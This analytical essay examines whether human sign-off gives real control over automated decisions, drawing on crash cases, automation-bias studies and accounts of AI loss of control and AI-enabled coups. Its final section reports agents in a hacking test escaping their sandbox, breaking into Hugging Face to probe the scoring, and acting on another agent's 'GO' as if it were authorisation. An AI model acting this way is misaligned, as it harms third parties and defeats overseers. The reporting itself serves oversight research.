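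Vasquez only partly fits Elish's description. She had a clear view of the road and working brakes, so she had more control in those last seconds than the operators at Three Mile Island had over their reactor. She deserved some blame. But she could not have restored the second operator or changed the braking design, and nobody who made those decisions faced a criminal charge. Htin goes too far in saying that her prosecution "absolved" the design failures. The NTSB documented those failures in detail, Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing, and Uber paid the family.

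### The Tesla verdict

A civil jury can divide responsibility for a loss, unlike a criminal court, which cannot find a defendant partly guilty. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) describes a case in which a jury did so. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo.

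The car had Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, which requires the driver to keep watching the road. Benavides's family and Angulo sued Tesla. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, they argued that the car was defective because it lacked three features:

- a restriction on where drivers could use Autopilot,
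- a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and
- automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane.

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Tesla's share of the compensation was $42.6 million, with $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others. A federal judge upheld the verdict in February 2026.

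Tesla has appealed. In its brief, the Chamber argues that McGee was pressing the accelerator and had overridden the car's safety features, and that no car sold in 2019 could have prevented the crash. It adds that the missing features were not standard at the time and that braking for hazards outside the lane could have caused false alarms. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to overturn the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The reduced punitive damages would be about $128 million if the court counted only Tesla's share of the compensation. The Chamber's web page on the case, last updated in July 2026, lists the appeal as pending.

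In another brief for Tesla, the Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) objects that punitive damages make no sense when the driver was primarily responsible. This confuses a party's share of responsibility with how badly it behaved. A bar that keeps serving an obviously drunk customer may be less responsible than the customer for the resulting crash but still deserve punishment. The Chamber makes the better objection that Tesla's conduct was not bad enough to warrant punitive damages, arguing that the car met or exceeded every industry standard of the time.

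Whatever the appeal court decides, the jury's finding shows that a driver's obvious carelessness does not always settle whether the manufacturer is responsible. McGee, like Vasquez, was looking away from the road, but the jury in his case also had to consider what the manufacturer could have done to prevent or allow for such behaviour.

### How people divide blame in experiments

To learn how people usually divide blame, researchers have put similar cases to groups larger than a single jury. In *Drivers Are Blamed More than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (2020), Awad and colleagues described crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. When only one made an error, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both made errors, participants blamed the machine less. The Uber crash fits this second pattern, since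 both the software and Vasquez failed.

Liu and Du appear to have found the opposite in *Blame Attribution Asymmetry in Human–Automation Cooperation* (2022). In four experiments with about 1,000 people in total, participants judged a crash more harshly when the automation caused it than when the human driver caused an equivalent one, and they blamed the automation and its creators more. The two results are compatible because Liu and Du compared crashes with a single culprit, whereas the human in Awad and colleagues' shared-error cases was also at fault and drew blame away from the machine. A company may therefore receive less blame if a careless human was supervising its system than if nobody was.

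Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor who had accepted or rejected an AI system's treatment advice and whose choice had harmed the patient. When the system had recommended the standard treatment, participants judged the doctor less harshly for following the advice than for rejecting it. When it had recommended an unusual treatment, they were not similarly lenient towards a doctor who rejected the advice.

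Bernstein and colleagues found a related effect in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), in which 1,334 US participants read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer. For the brain bleed, 50% sided with the patient suing the radiologist when an AI system had also missed it, and 73% did when the system had detected it. For the cancer, the figures were 64% and 79%.

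These participants read short descriptions by themselves, whereas jurors hear days of evidence and argue with one another. The medical studies also asked only about the doctor, so they do not show how people would divide blame between the doctor, the hospital and the developer. Still, the studies suggest that people blame a reviewer more for being wrong when she disagreed with a machine than when she agreed with it. The benefits officer would then have a personal reason to sign what the system recommends, even when she has doubts.

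### Whether naming someone creates control

Organisations often respond to worries about AI by naming a person who is "accountable" for the system. Naming someone does not by itself make them accountable in either of the two senses Bovens distinguishes in *Two Concepts of Accountability*. The first is a virtue, which people have if they behave openly and responsibly. The second is a mechanism, an arrangement in which a forum can hold them to account.

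There is nevertheless a serious argument that accountability leads to control, because people who expect a forum to question them will change their behaviour beforehand. Suppose a tribunal can question the manager about every wrongful refusal and recommend his dismissal. He then has a strong reason to measure the error rate, hire more reviewers and demand better software before it calls him. If the agency refuses him the means, he has a reason to turn down the job, and if he does, the agency at least learns that nobody can do it properly.

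Uber's conduct after the crash gives this argument some support. The company stopped suppressing emergency braking, kept Volvo's braking system on and put a second operator back in the car. It also installed cameras that alerted a supervisor when a driver looked away for several seconds. But Uber made these changes after a death, a suspension and outside reviews, so it is hard to tell how much the prospect of having to answer for another crash contributed to them.

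Uber's conduct before the crash shows how the incentive can fail. The company prohibited operators from using phones and had penalties for breaking the rule. But supervisors rarely watched the videos, so operators had little reason to expect to be caught. Vasquez had never received a reprimand and had won an award for her performance a few months earlier.

Even a vigilant forum cannot produce control if the person it questions has no power to change the system. The officer cannot change the system or reduce her workload. If the agency holds her to account for every error, she can ask her manager for these changes, but if he refuses, she may focus on protecting herself. Htin describes how social workers who use predictive software can be trapped in this way. People blame them for ignoring the data if they override the software and a tragedy follows, and for enforcing its bias if they follow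 it and it discriminates.

A person also needs information, or a way to get it. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) reports experiments in which AI tools that gave direct answers led people to rely on them more over time. That reliance made people worse at noticing even obvious errors when the tools later gave wrong answers. The threat of consequences may make a reviewer look harder, but she still cannot see a fact that is missing from the file. The manager can order a detailed check of a random sample of claims. Making him answer for the error rate could therefore lead to better information, but making the officer answer for it probably would not.

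Liability adds little incentive if the person who owes the money cannot pay. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Suppose a small supplier has assets of 2 million and sells software with a 1% chance of causing losses of 50 million. The expected harm is 500,000, so a precaution that removes the risk for 100,000 is worth taking. But the supplier can lose no more than its 2 million, so its expected loss is only 20,000, and it saves money by skipping the precaution. The officer is even less able to pay, since a few dozen wrongful refusals could cost more than her annual salary.

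Legislators can address this by requiring suppliers to carry insurance for the full loss. An insurer facing a 50 million claim has a reason to charge careless suppliers more, which gives suppliers a reason to take the precaution. This works only if the insurer can tell which suppliers are careless. If it charges them all the same premium, a supplier that skips the precaution still saves 100,000 and no longer risks its own 2 million.

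## Why a signature does not show control

Holding someone accountable or liable for a decision gives them a reason to control it, but not the ability. Many organisations nonetheless treat a required signature as proof that a person has control. Spatola finds this reasoning throughout current US policy on AI in government, including the White House's National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence. The reasoning is that accountability stays intact when the system assists and a person reviews its output.

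### Six claims behind one signature

Applied to a refusal that the benefits officer signed, the reasoning runs like this:

1. The officer signed the refusal.
2. So she had the authority to refuse the claim.
3. So the refusal depended on her.
4. So she could have steered it.
5. So she is responsible for it.
6. So the system is under human control.

Each claim sounds like a restatement of the one before, but each needs its own evidence.

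A signature is usually good evidence of authority, because most offices restrict who can sign. But a temporary worker may sign without having been appointed, or an officer may approve a sum above her limit.

A decision does not necessarily depend on the person who has authority over it. Suppose recommendations take effect after two days unless an officer objects. An officer who signs on the first day has used her authority, but the claimant would have received the same letter if she had done nothing.

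A decision can depend on someone who can't steer it. Suppose a bank vault opens only when two people turn their keys. A clerk in a back room holds the second key and turns it whenever a light comes on. The vault can't open without her, but she can't keep thieves out because she doesn't know who is at the door.

Showing that a person was steering does not show that she is responsible if she has a justification or an excuse. The word "responsible" is also ambiguous. A manager who calls the officer responsible may mean only that she must answer to a tribunal, while his listeners think he means that she is to blame and assume that she must have had control.

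The last claim generalizes from one decision to a whole system. Suppose ten excellent officers each read 100 files. After an update, the system starts requiring a document that lodgers rarely have, and it recommends refusal in 25 of the 1,000 files. Each officer sees two or three of these refusals, and each one looks like ordinary missing paperwork. All ten officers may review their own files well without anyone noticing the update's effect.

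| Inference | In the officer's case | Extra fact that would secure it |
|---|---|---|
| She signed, so she had authority | Holds | A valid appointment that covered this decision on that day |
| She had authority, so the decision depended on her | Holds | The decision could not take effect by default, and nobody else would have signed it |
| The decision depended on her, so she could have steered it | Fails for the 900 unread files and is doubtful for the other 100 | She would probably have noticed and changed a wrong recommendation, and left a right one alone |
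| She could have steered it, so she is to blame for it | Seldom arises, because she could steer so few | She fell short of a duty and had no good excuse |
| She is responsible, so the system is under human control | Fails | Somebody can see the results across all the files and can change or stop the system |

### How much a signature tells a claimant

The step from dependence to steering is the weakest, and in the batch the officer's signature adds little assurance that a recommendation is correct. Of all the system's recommendations, 5% were wrong. The officer let 984 through unchanged, and 42 of those were wrong, or about 4.3%. A claimant who learns that a human approved the system's recommendation can therefore lower their estimate of the chance of a mistake only from 5% to 4.3%.

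A better reviewer's signature would be worth more. Suppose she never reverses a correct recommendation and catches a share *c* of the wrong ones. The chance that a recommendation she approves is wrong is then

0.05(1 − *c*) / [0.05(1 − *c*) + 0.95].

To reduce this to 1%, she would have to catch about 81% of the system's errors. In many experiments, reviewers have caught a much smaller share.

### Green's survey of oversight policies

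Doubts about human oversight are older than today's AI models. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. The evidence suggested that people could not do what the policies asked of them. The policies also made faulty algorithms look acceptable, because an agency could point to the human overseer instead of fixing the algorithm.

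Green found that letting staff override an algorithm, explaining its output to them or requiring their review to be "meaningful" does not reliably get its errors corrected. He also warned that such policies shift blame to frontline staff. He would instead put the burden on the agency, which would have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works before adopting it. The public would have a chance to review both.

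Green also points to workload. He told the Financial Times in 2025 that the people who oversee automated account bans "are on a tight schedule" (quoted in the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025).

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment from this earlier period in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% and 46% correctly, so even they got most of the misleading cases wrong.

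### Recent experiments with wrong advice

In a study by Biro and colleagues (2025), doctors did little better with written messages. According to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care doctors handled 18 invented patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply they could edit before sending. Four of the drafts contained errors. Epocrates reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors did not adequately deal with the errors. The doctors sent 35–45% of the faulty drafts unedited. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, all but one of the doctors sent at least one reply containing an error, yet 75% of them considered the drafts safe.

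If a benefits officer read every file and caught 30% of the errors without adding any, about 3.6% of the recommendations she approved would still be wrong.

Training does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial held in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They diagnosed six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. One group received sound suggestions. For the other group, the researchers planted serious errors in the suggestions for three of the six cases.

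The newsletter AI-Rx reports average scores of 84.9% for the group with sound suggestions and 73.3% for the group with planted errors. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the gap on the other three was about 23 percentage points. The trial used GPT-4o, now an old model, but because the researchers planted the errors, the result is better evidence about the doctors than about the model. The result doesn't show that the course was useless, because every doctor in the trial had taken it.

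*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which time pressure made mistakes worse but not more common. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated what percentage of the cells in each of 20 images were tumour cells. At least two weeks later, they repeated the task while seeing an AI system's estimates. They judged half the images under a time limit.

In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates, or about 7%, an expert gave up a correct answer after seeing a wrong one from the AI. Experts corrected 29 wrong answers after seeing good advice. The time limit did not change how often bad advice led experts to give up a correct answer, but it made their answers less accurate when this happened. They relied on the AI more when they were in a hurry.

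Even so, the experts' overall performance improved with the AI. This is compatible with the counts of 38 and 29, because an estimate can move closer to the truth without changing from wrong to right. An agency that looked only at average accuracy would conclude that the arrangement worked and miss the cases where experts had been right until they saw the advice.

These experiments probably overstate how well the benefits officer would catch errors. In the study of patient messages, four of the 18 drafts (22%) were wrong, compared with 5% of the recommendations in her batch. A research review by Lyell and Coiera, cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), found that people made more errors of over-reliance when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Every participant also had the case in front of them, whereas the officer never opened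 most of her files.

### What explanations change

Explaining a system's reasons to a reviewer, so that they can look for bad ones, does not necessarily improve the reviewer's decisions. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations written by a language model changed how much people relied on the AI's predictions, but not how accurate their decisions were. People followed correct predictions more often than incorrect ones, and this difference was clearest when they saw the prediction without an explanation.

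Many people may not read explanations closely. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers hid an attention test inside an AI's explanation, and 87% of the participants who saw it failed. The researchers concede that they hid it too well. Participants who looked at the material for only a few seconds still seemed to be trying, and accuracy across the experiment rose from 65.5% before the AI's suggestion to 72.3% after it. A quick look can be a reasonable way to use advice that is mostly right, but it is a poor way to find the errors.

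The kind of error also matters. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) tested AI help for people reporting illegal online content. Errors close to the right answer lowered accuracy the most, and plainly out-of-scope errors lowered it the least. An assistant designed to help people weigh the evidence, instead of explaining a recommendation, reduced the damage from near misses but did not stop people from removing too much when the AI's advice was too broad.

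A benefits officer will find it easier to catch a refusal based on another person's file than one based on last year's rent. The second looks like a normal decision, and the officer would find the mistake only by checking the current rent.

### Reviewing the work of AI agents

An AI agent that carries out a long task gives its reviewer much more to check than a single recommendation. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch an agent's errors from its output alone, so they need to supervise it while it works.

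Watching the work is not enough for control either. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They were active and felt confident, but they missed defects that gave no visible sign. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking an agent that operates a computer. With the usual long display of the agent's steps, participants missed small errors that had large effects. With a new interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

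An organisation that judged its oversight by how busy, quick or confident reviewers were would have approved of most of these people.

*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) traces who introduced and who caught each error in a laboratory team of one human and several AI agents. The errors arose during the work and were not planted. In three experiments, the human caught 12%, 12% and 26% of the subordinate agents' errors. Agents also caught some of their own errors and each other's. The human's supervision helped, but it was not the main reason for the team's accuracy.

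### Why reviewers let doubts pass

Some reviewers notice a problem and sign anyway. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines Avola, a tool that helps caseworkers decide on benefits. According to the public register of algorithms, Avola makes no decisions and the caseworker has the final say. A participant from a civil society group pointed out that the register does not describe the conditions in which caseworkers decide. They may be short of time, and if they depart from Avola's recommendation, they may also have to write a report justifying it. Quality-assurance staff then check whether the departure was warranted.

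This was a concern about how the office might work, not a measurement of what caseworkers do. But if agreeing takes one click and disagreeing takes a 20-minute report, an officer with 1,000 files has an incentive to agree, because she has time to disagree on very few of them. She has the same authority over each file as before, but the report makes it harder to use.

### An arrest in Detroit

Several people can review an AI error in turn without stopping it. Green discusses a wrongful arrest in Detroit that followed a facial recognition match. The Michigan State Police were looking for a man who had stolen watches, and they ran a poor-quality image from a shop's security camera through the software. The software matched it to an old driving-licence photo of Robert Williams, who had nothing to do with the theft. The police warned in their report on the match that it was only a lead and not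 grounds for an arrest.

A detective put Williams's photo in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor who had seen the theft only on video. She picked him out. A magistrate approved a warrant, and in January 2020 officers arrested Williams outside his home and held him for about 30 hours. Prosecutors later dropped the case. Under the 2024 settlement in *Williams v. City of Detroit*, the city paid $300,000, and its police may no longer arrest anyone based solely on a facial recognition result.

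The magistrate had the authority to approve or refuse the warrant, but the line-up had made the software's mistake look like independent evidence. The software chose Williams because his photo resembled the man in the video, so it is no surprise that someone who knew the thief only from the video chose him too. Another signature would have helped only if the person signing had new information, such as where Williams was on the day of the theft.

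### What sign-off can do

Sign-off can still be useful, because human review sometimes catches a large share of errors. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. The conditions were favourable, because a clinician who was in the room knows what the patient said and a garbled sentence stands out. Omissions are harder to spot. Review also takes time. In one simulation, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each note.

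A careful reader can catch an AI system's error in a single case. In *Fault Lines* (2026), a study of AI in the UK public sector, an interviewee described a social worker who used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment. Like the clinicians, she already knew the case, and when she read the summary she found that it described something completely different. If she had not read it, the client might not have received the right care plan.

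A required signature also has uses that don't depend on catching errors. It slows the process down. If a faulty update made the system recommend refusing every claim, refusals could go out only as fast as officers signed them, and somebody might notice the problem before the second batch. A signature also records who approved what and when, so a tribunal knows whom to question. It may also deter abuse, because a manager who wants to refuse a personal enemy's claim needs another person to sign the refusal.

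The officer's signature looks the same on a file she studied for half an hour and on one she never opened. If she had to mark each file as read or unread, and did so accurately, the agency would know how much review its claimants were getting.

People do not always defer to machines. Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, which was sometimes wrong, from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%.

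Those percentages include trials in which the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues estimate that the chance of following wrong advice was about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public. They suggest that military training helps but cannot prove it. The groups also took the test three years apart. The cadets were better at identifying aircraft in the practice rounds, though the comparison adjusts for that.

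They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, far more often than they followed wrong advice. The 45% figure is probably too high. Each cadet had five easy rounds, and four in nine of those should have come with AI advice, which makes about 524 trials. The study's total is 516, which is close to that number, so it seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. Cadets who kept their answer in those trials did not reject any advice.

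Other evidence of excessive distrust is stronger. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), people received advice that they knew was 85% accurate. They followed it 4.5 percentage points less often when they had reason to care how others saw them, even with no money at stake. When they rejected the advice, their own answers were right only about 25% of the time. An agency that judged its officers by how often they overruled the system could encourage the same behaviour, with officers reversing some recommendations mainly to appear independent.

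Rejecting a system's warning has sometimes been fatal. Kahn and colleagues recall that in 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American warship, rejected their combat system's correct identification of an Iranian airliner as civilian and shot it down.

Judges also overrule software often. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, cites a trial in which judges followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time. Some judges do better than the algorithms they overrule. In a medical trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a statistical test could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not, so the doctors were probably not copying its assessments. The comparison did not show whether they would have caught its mistakes.

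The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that how strongly people over-rely seems to vary with the task, the interface and how far they expect to be held accountable. An agency therefore cannot assume either that its reviewers are careless or that they are in control, and has to test them on its own files.

### Two mistakes in the other direction

The officer's excuse for the wrongful refusals is that she had little control. That excuse does not cover the manager who set her workload, so the manager may still be responsible for them.

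Organisations can benefit when a signature is mistaken for control. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight gives people "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm". If the officer who signed takes the blame, she becomes a moral crumple zone, a person blamed for a failure she had little power to prevent. If a tribunal clears her because she had no time to read the files, but doesn't examine who arranged her workload, those people avoid blame in this case also.

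The other mistake is to infer that the system is in control because it has a strong influence. The system determined the result in all 900 unread files, but it does not control the outcomes, because it receives no information about what happens to claimants and cannot correct its recommendations. If the managers raise the threshold for refusal, the system will recommend fewer refusals and do nothing to bring the number back up.

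If the officer lacks control, her managers may have it, since they can change the threshold or switch the system off. But if they never look at the error rate, then possibly no one has control. The model and the old settings then determine the decisions without controlling them, just as a current moves a boat without steering it when the helmsman is asleep.

### Matching responsibility to ability

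Flemisch and colleagues proposed a rule for designing systems in which people and machines work together. An agent's authority should not exceed its ability, and its responsibility should not exceed its authority:

ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility.

Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful human control*, include this rule in one of four properties that they think a system needs for people to control it in a way that matters morally. They use "ability" to cover skill, the chance to perceive what is going on, and resources such as time and tools. A car that alerts its driver at the last second has reduced the driver's ability, however skilled the driver is. They also describe a manager who has the final say on hiring but merely signs off on an AI system's recommendations. They argue that giving someone final authority does not by itself enable them to act on their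 responsibility.

The officer's job breaks the rule badly. Her ability covers at most 100 files, but her authority covers 1,000. If her contract makes her answer for every signature, her responsibility also covers 1,000. Each of the obvious changes fixes only part of the problem.

| Change | What it achieves | What it leaves undone |
|---|---|---|
| Stop blaming her for files she had no time to read | Her responsibility falls to about 100 files | Nobody checks the other 900 |
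| Give her only 100 files | Her authority falls to what she can read | She may still add as many errors as she removes |
| Give her better evidence and feedback | She judges each file more accurately | She still has no time for 900 of them |
| Let her question claimants, return files and halt a batch | She can act on what she notices | She notices nothing in a file she never opens |

An agency could also satisfy the rule by taking away both the officer's authority and her responsibility and letting the software run unchecked. She would no longer be treated unfairly, but the claimants would be no better off. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues reduce this danger by requiring that whatever the people and machines are able and permitted to do be traceable to responsible people, such as engineers, managers and users. At the benefits agency, someone with enough ability must therefore be responsible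 for each file, even if that person is not the officer.

The agency could have every file read by hiring nine more officers, but it could get much of the benefit by hiring two. The three officers could read all 300 recommended refusals, 100 each. The 700 recommended grants would take effect without a signature. The manager would be responsible for those grants and have staff check a random sample. The officers would have authority only over refusals, where a mistake leaves someone without money.

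They would also need better information than the officer has now. They could see the claimant's evidence before the recommendation, so that they form their own view, and learn afterwards which of their reversals were mistakes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training overseers on cases where the system is known to be wrong. It adds that overseers need a clear role and the authority to disagree without harming their careers. The agency could therefore require a short written reason for every refusal, whether or not the officer follows the system, so that disagreeing takes no more effort than agreeing.

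Officers would need more options than "grant" and "refuse". An officer who finds that the rent on file is a year old should be able to ask the claimant for a current figure. An officer who sees the same odd refusal three times in a morning should be able to stop the batch until someone has looked into it.

Suppose half of the system's 50 errors are wrongful refusals, and with these changes the officers catch 80% of them and reverse 1% of the correct refusals. They would correct 20 of the 25 wrongful refusals and create about three wrongful grants. Their responsibility for refusals would roughly match what they can do. If planted test claims showed that they caught only 30%, about 17 or 18 wrongful refusals would still go out in every batch, each signed by an officer who had read the file. The agency would have to give the officers better evidence or stop using the system to recommend refusals.

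## Which kind of control claims about AI power mean

An agency can plant test claims to find out whether its officers control the decisions they sign. Nobody can run a similar test on the claim that humanity is losing control to AI, and people who make that claim don't always mean the same thing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is about effective control over AI systems, *Gradual Disempowerment* is about people's influence on their own societies, and *AI-Enabled Coups* is about which people have effective control.

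### Systems that nobody can stop

The Safety Report uses "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely hard or impossible. People lose the ability to stop or correct the systems, but they may keep their authority over them. For example, if a model copied itself to computers that its developer could not reach, the developer would still have the right to delete it.

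According to the Safety Report, people would lose control of AI systems only if the systems were able to undermine human control, tended to use that ability, and had the opportunity to do so. The tendency could arise by accident, because a system rewarded for good results in training may learn to earn the reward in ways its developers did not intend. If it could also hide its behaviour and had access to enough computers, people might discover the problem too late. The report judged in early 2026 that AI systems did not yet have the necessary abilities.

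*Reframing AI Loss of Control* objects that definitions of this kind concern control over AI, whereas people mostly care about controlling other things, such as their food supply. Suppose every supermarket in a country orders its stock through AI systems that obey their owners perfectly. If all the systems misread the same sales figures, the shelves could be empty for a week. Shoppers would then have lost control of their food supply, even though no AI system had escaped anyone's control or gained control for itself.

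The objection shows that the definition is too narrow to cover every way people could lose control because of AI. It may still usefully define one danger, since a powerful system that nobody can stop would threaten most other things people want. Chin and colleagues also cite Stix and colleagues, who grade losses of control by severity and persistence. By that standard, an escape that lasts an afternoon is a small loss of control, but the Safety Report's definition would exclude it.

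### Votes that no longer matter

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could lose their influence even if no AI system breaks free and AI's abilities improve only gradually. The argument starts from the premise that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers.

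If AI can do a job more cheaply, each company has a reason to use it, whatever the effect on society. As wages shrink, a government may rely more on taxes from AI companies than on taxes from workers. It then has less to lose by ignoring its citizens, who have less money and bargaining power to object. These changes reinforce one another because the companies that gain from them can press for laws that push them further.

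Citizens could keep all their formal authority while this happened. They would still vote, and ministers would still sign laws, but AI systems would write the laws, advise the ministers and shape what voters read. People might end up "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", in words Chin and colleagues quote from the paper. This could happen even if people's incomes rose, because their share of the influence could still shrink.

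*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume technology will keep progressing without interruption while people gradually lose power. That assumption is open to doubt, because people who lose their jobs can vote for parties that promise to restrict AI, and they can strike, sue or boycott. If millions of people were losing their livelihoods, unrest might also stop the construction of data centres.

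Kulveit and colleagues could reply that people would be losing the influence they need to resist. But they would lose it gradually, so they would still have plenty at the start. The argument therefore depends on people failing to notice the trend, or failing to agree on what to do, until they have too little influence left to reverse it. Kulveit and colleagues think people can avoid this by anticipating it, limiting the growth of AI's influence and strengthening their own.

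### Power in a few hands

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize a country. Anyone attempting a coup has always needed many people to cooperate, and those people can refuse. In August 1991, a coup in Moscow failed partly because special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament building. A leader whose soldiers and officials were AI systems would not face that obstacle.

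Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which AI could make a coup easier. A head of state could openly replace soldiers and officials with systems that obey only the leader. A developer could build a hidden loyalty into systems that other people then use in the army or the government. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that was much better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion or hacking.

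Humans would have effective control in each case, so the Safety Report's definition would not count any of them as a loss of control. Its phrase "anyone's control" covers a dictator's control as well as a parliament's.

The argument assumes that AI systems will do what the plotters want. If the systems tend to act otherwise, a leader who replaces the army with them may lose power to them, and no loyal officers will be left to switch them off. This risk gives a plotter good reason to hesitate, but it should not reassure other citizens much, because they lose control in either case.

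The possibility of a coup also complicates the case for obedient AI. Obedience makes a system less likely to become unstoppable, but more useful to someone plotting a coup. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, and that auditors look for hidden loyalties. Training a system to refuse such orders deliberately reduces its commander's control over it.

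### Which humans remain in control

Suppose the head of the benefits agency assures parliament that "humans remain in control" of its decisions. This is true in the sense that an officer with the authority to decide signs each one, but false in the sense that nobody finds and corrects the mistakes in the 900 unread files.

Then suppose the head secretly has the supplier change a setting so that the system recommends refusing 100 more claims in each batch. The head checks every week that spending is falling as planned and adjusts the setting if it is not. A human now has effective control over spending, so the assurance is truer than before. But more claimants go without money they are entitled to, and parliament has lost control of a policy it had the right to set.

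The same ambiguity affects the three accounts of AI power.

| Account | Who may keep formal authority | Who has effective control |
|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Developers and governments | No human |
| *Gradual Disempowerment* | Voters, officials and company owners | Possibly nobody |
| *AI-Enabled Coups* | The lawful government, until the plotters replace it | A few people |

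Chin and colleagues say that control is always relative to who has it and at what level. An engineer who can shut down a program controls the program, but a country full of such engineers could still be unable to steer its economy. An assurance that humans are in control is therefore hard to assess until the speaker says which humans control what.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were taking a test of hacking ability on computers that were supposed to have no internet access. They found a way to leave messages for one another on a shared server, used flaws in that server to reach the internet, and then entered Hugging Face's systems.

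METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the improvised message board and about 700 joined the attack. METR, which evaluates AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed, so they looked for ways to cheat. They already had answers that would have passed, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to check how they got those answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how agents got their answers, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

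OpenAI had the right to run the test on its own computers but not to enter Hugging Face's, so it could not give its agents that right. Its instructions also allowed the agents only one specified way of solving each task. The agents often recognised in their reasoning that the attack went beyond those instructions.

In one exchange that OpenAI published, an agent held back because the action was unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first carried on, noting that "GO authorization arrived". The second agent had no authority to approve the action, but its message influenced the first agent because it looked like authorisation.

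The agents caused the break-in, but it is hard to say how much each contributed. Some refused to take part and the attack went ahead without them, so perhaps few of the 700 were necessary. METR also thinks the group reached some milestones that no agent would have reached alone. One agent, for example, assigned hundreds of tasks to others.

People at OpenAI also affected the outcome. They had restarted the tests on 7 July after an earlier security problem, and they ran them without many of the safeguards in the company's public products in order to measure the models' full capabilities. In later experiments, OpenAI found that adding ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software could make the models over 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems during the test.

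### Who could have stopped the attack

OpenAI had the power to stop the tests, and its technical report describes several warnings that staff had before the attack. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and noticed forbidden internet access. On 27 June, an alarm led staff to a hacking test in which agents were again using the shared server to exchange messages. The staff on call advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the test.

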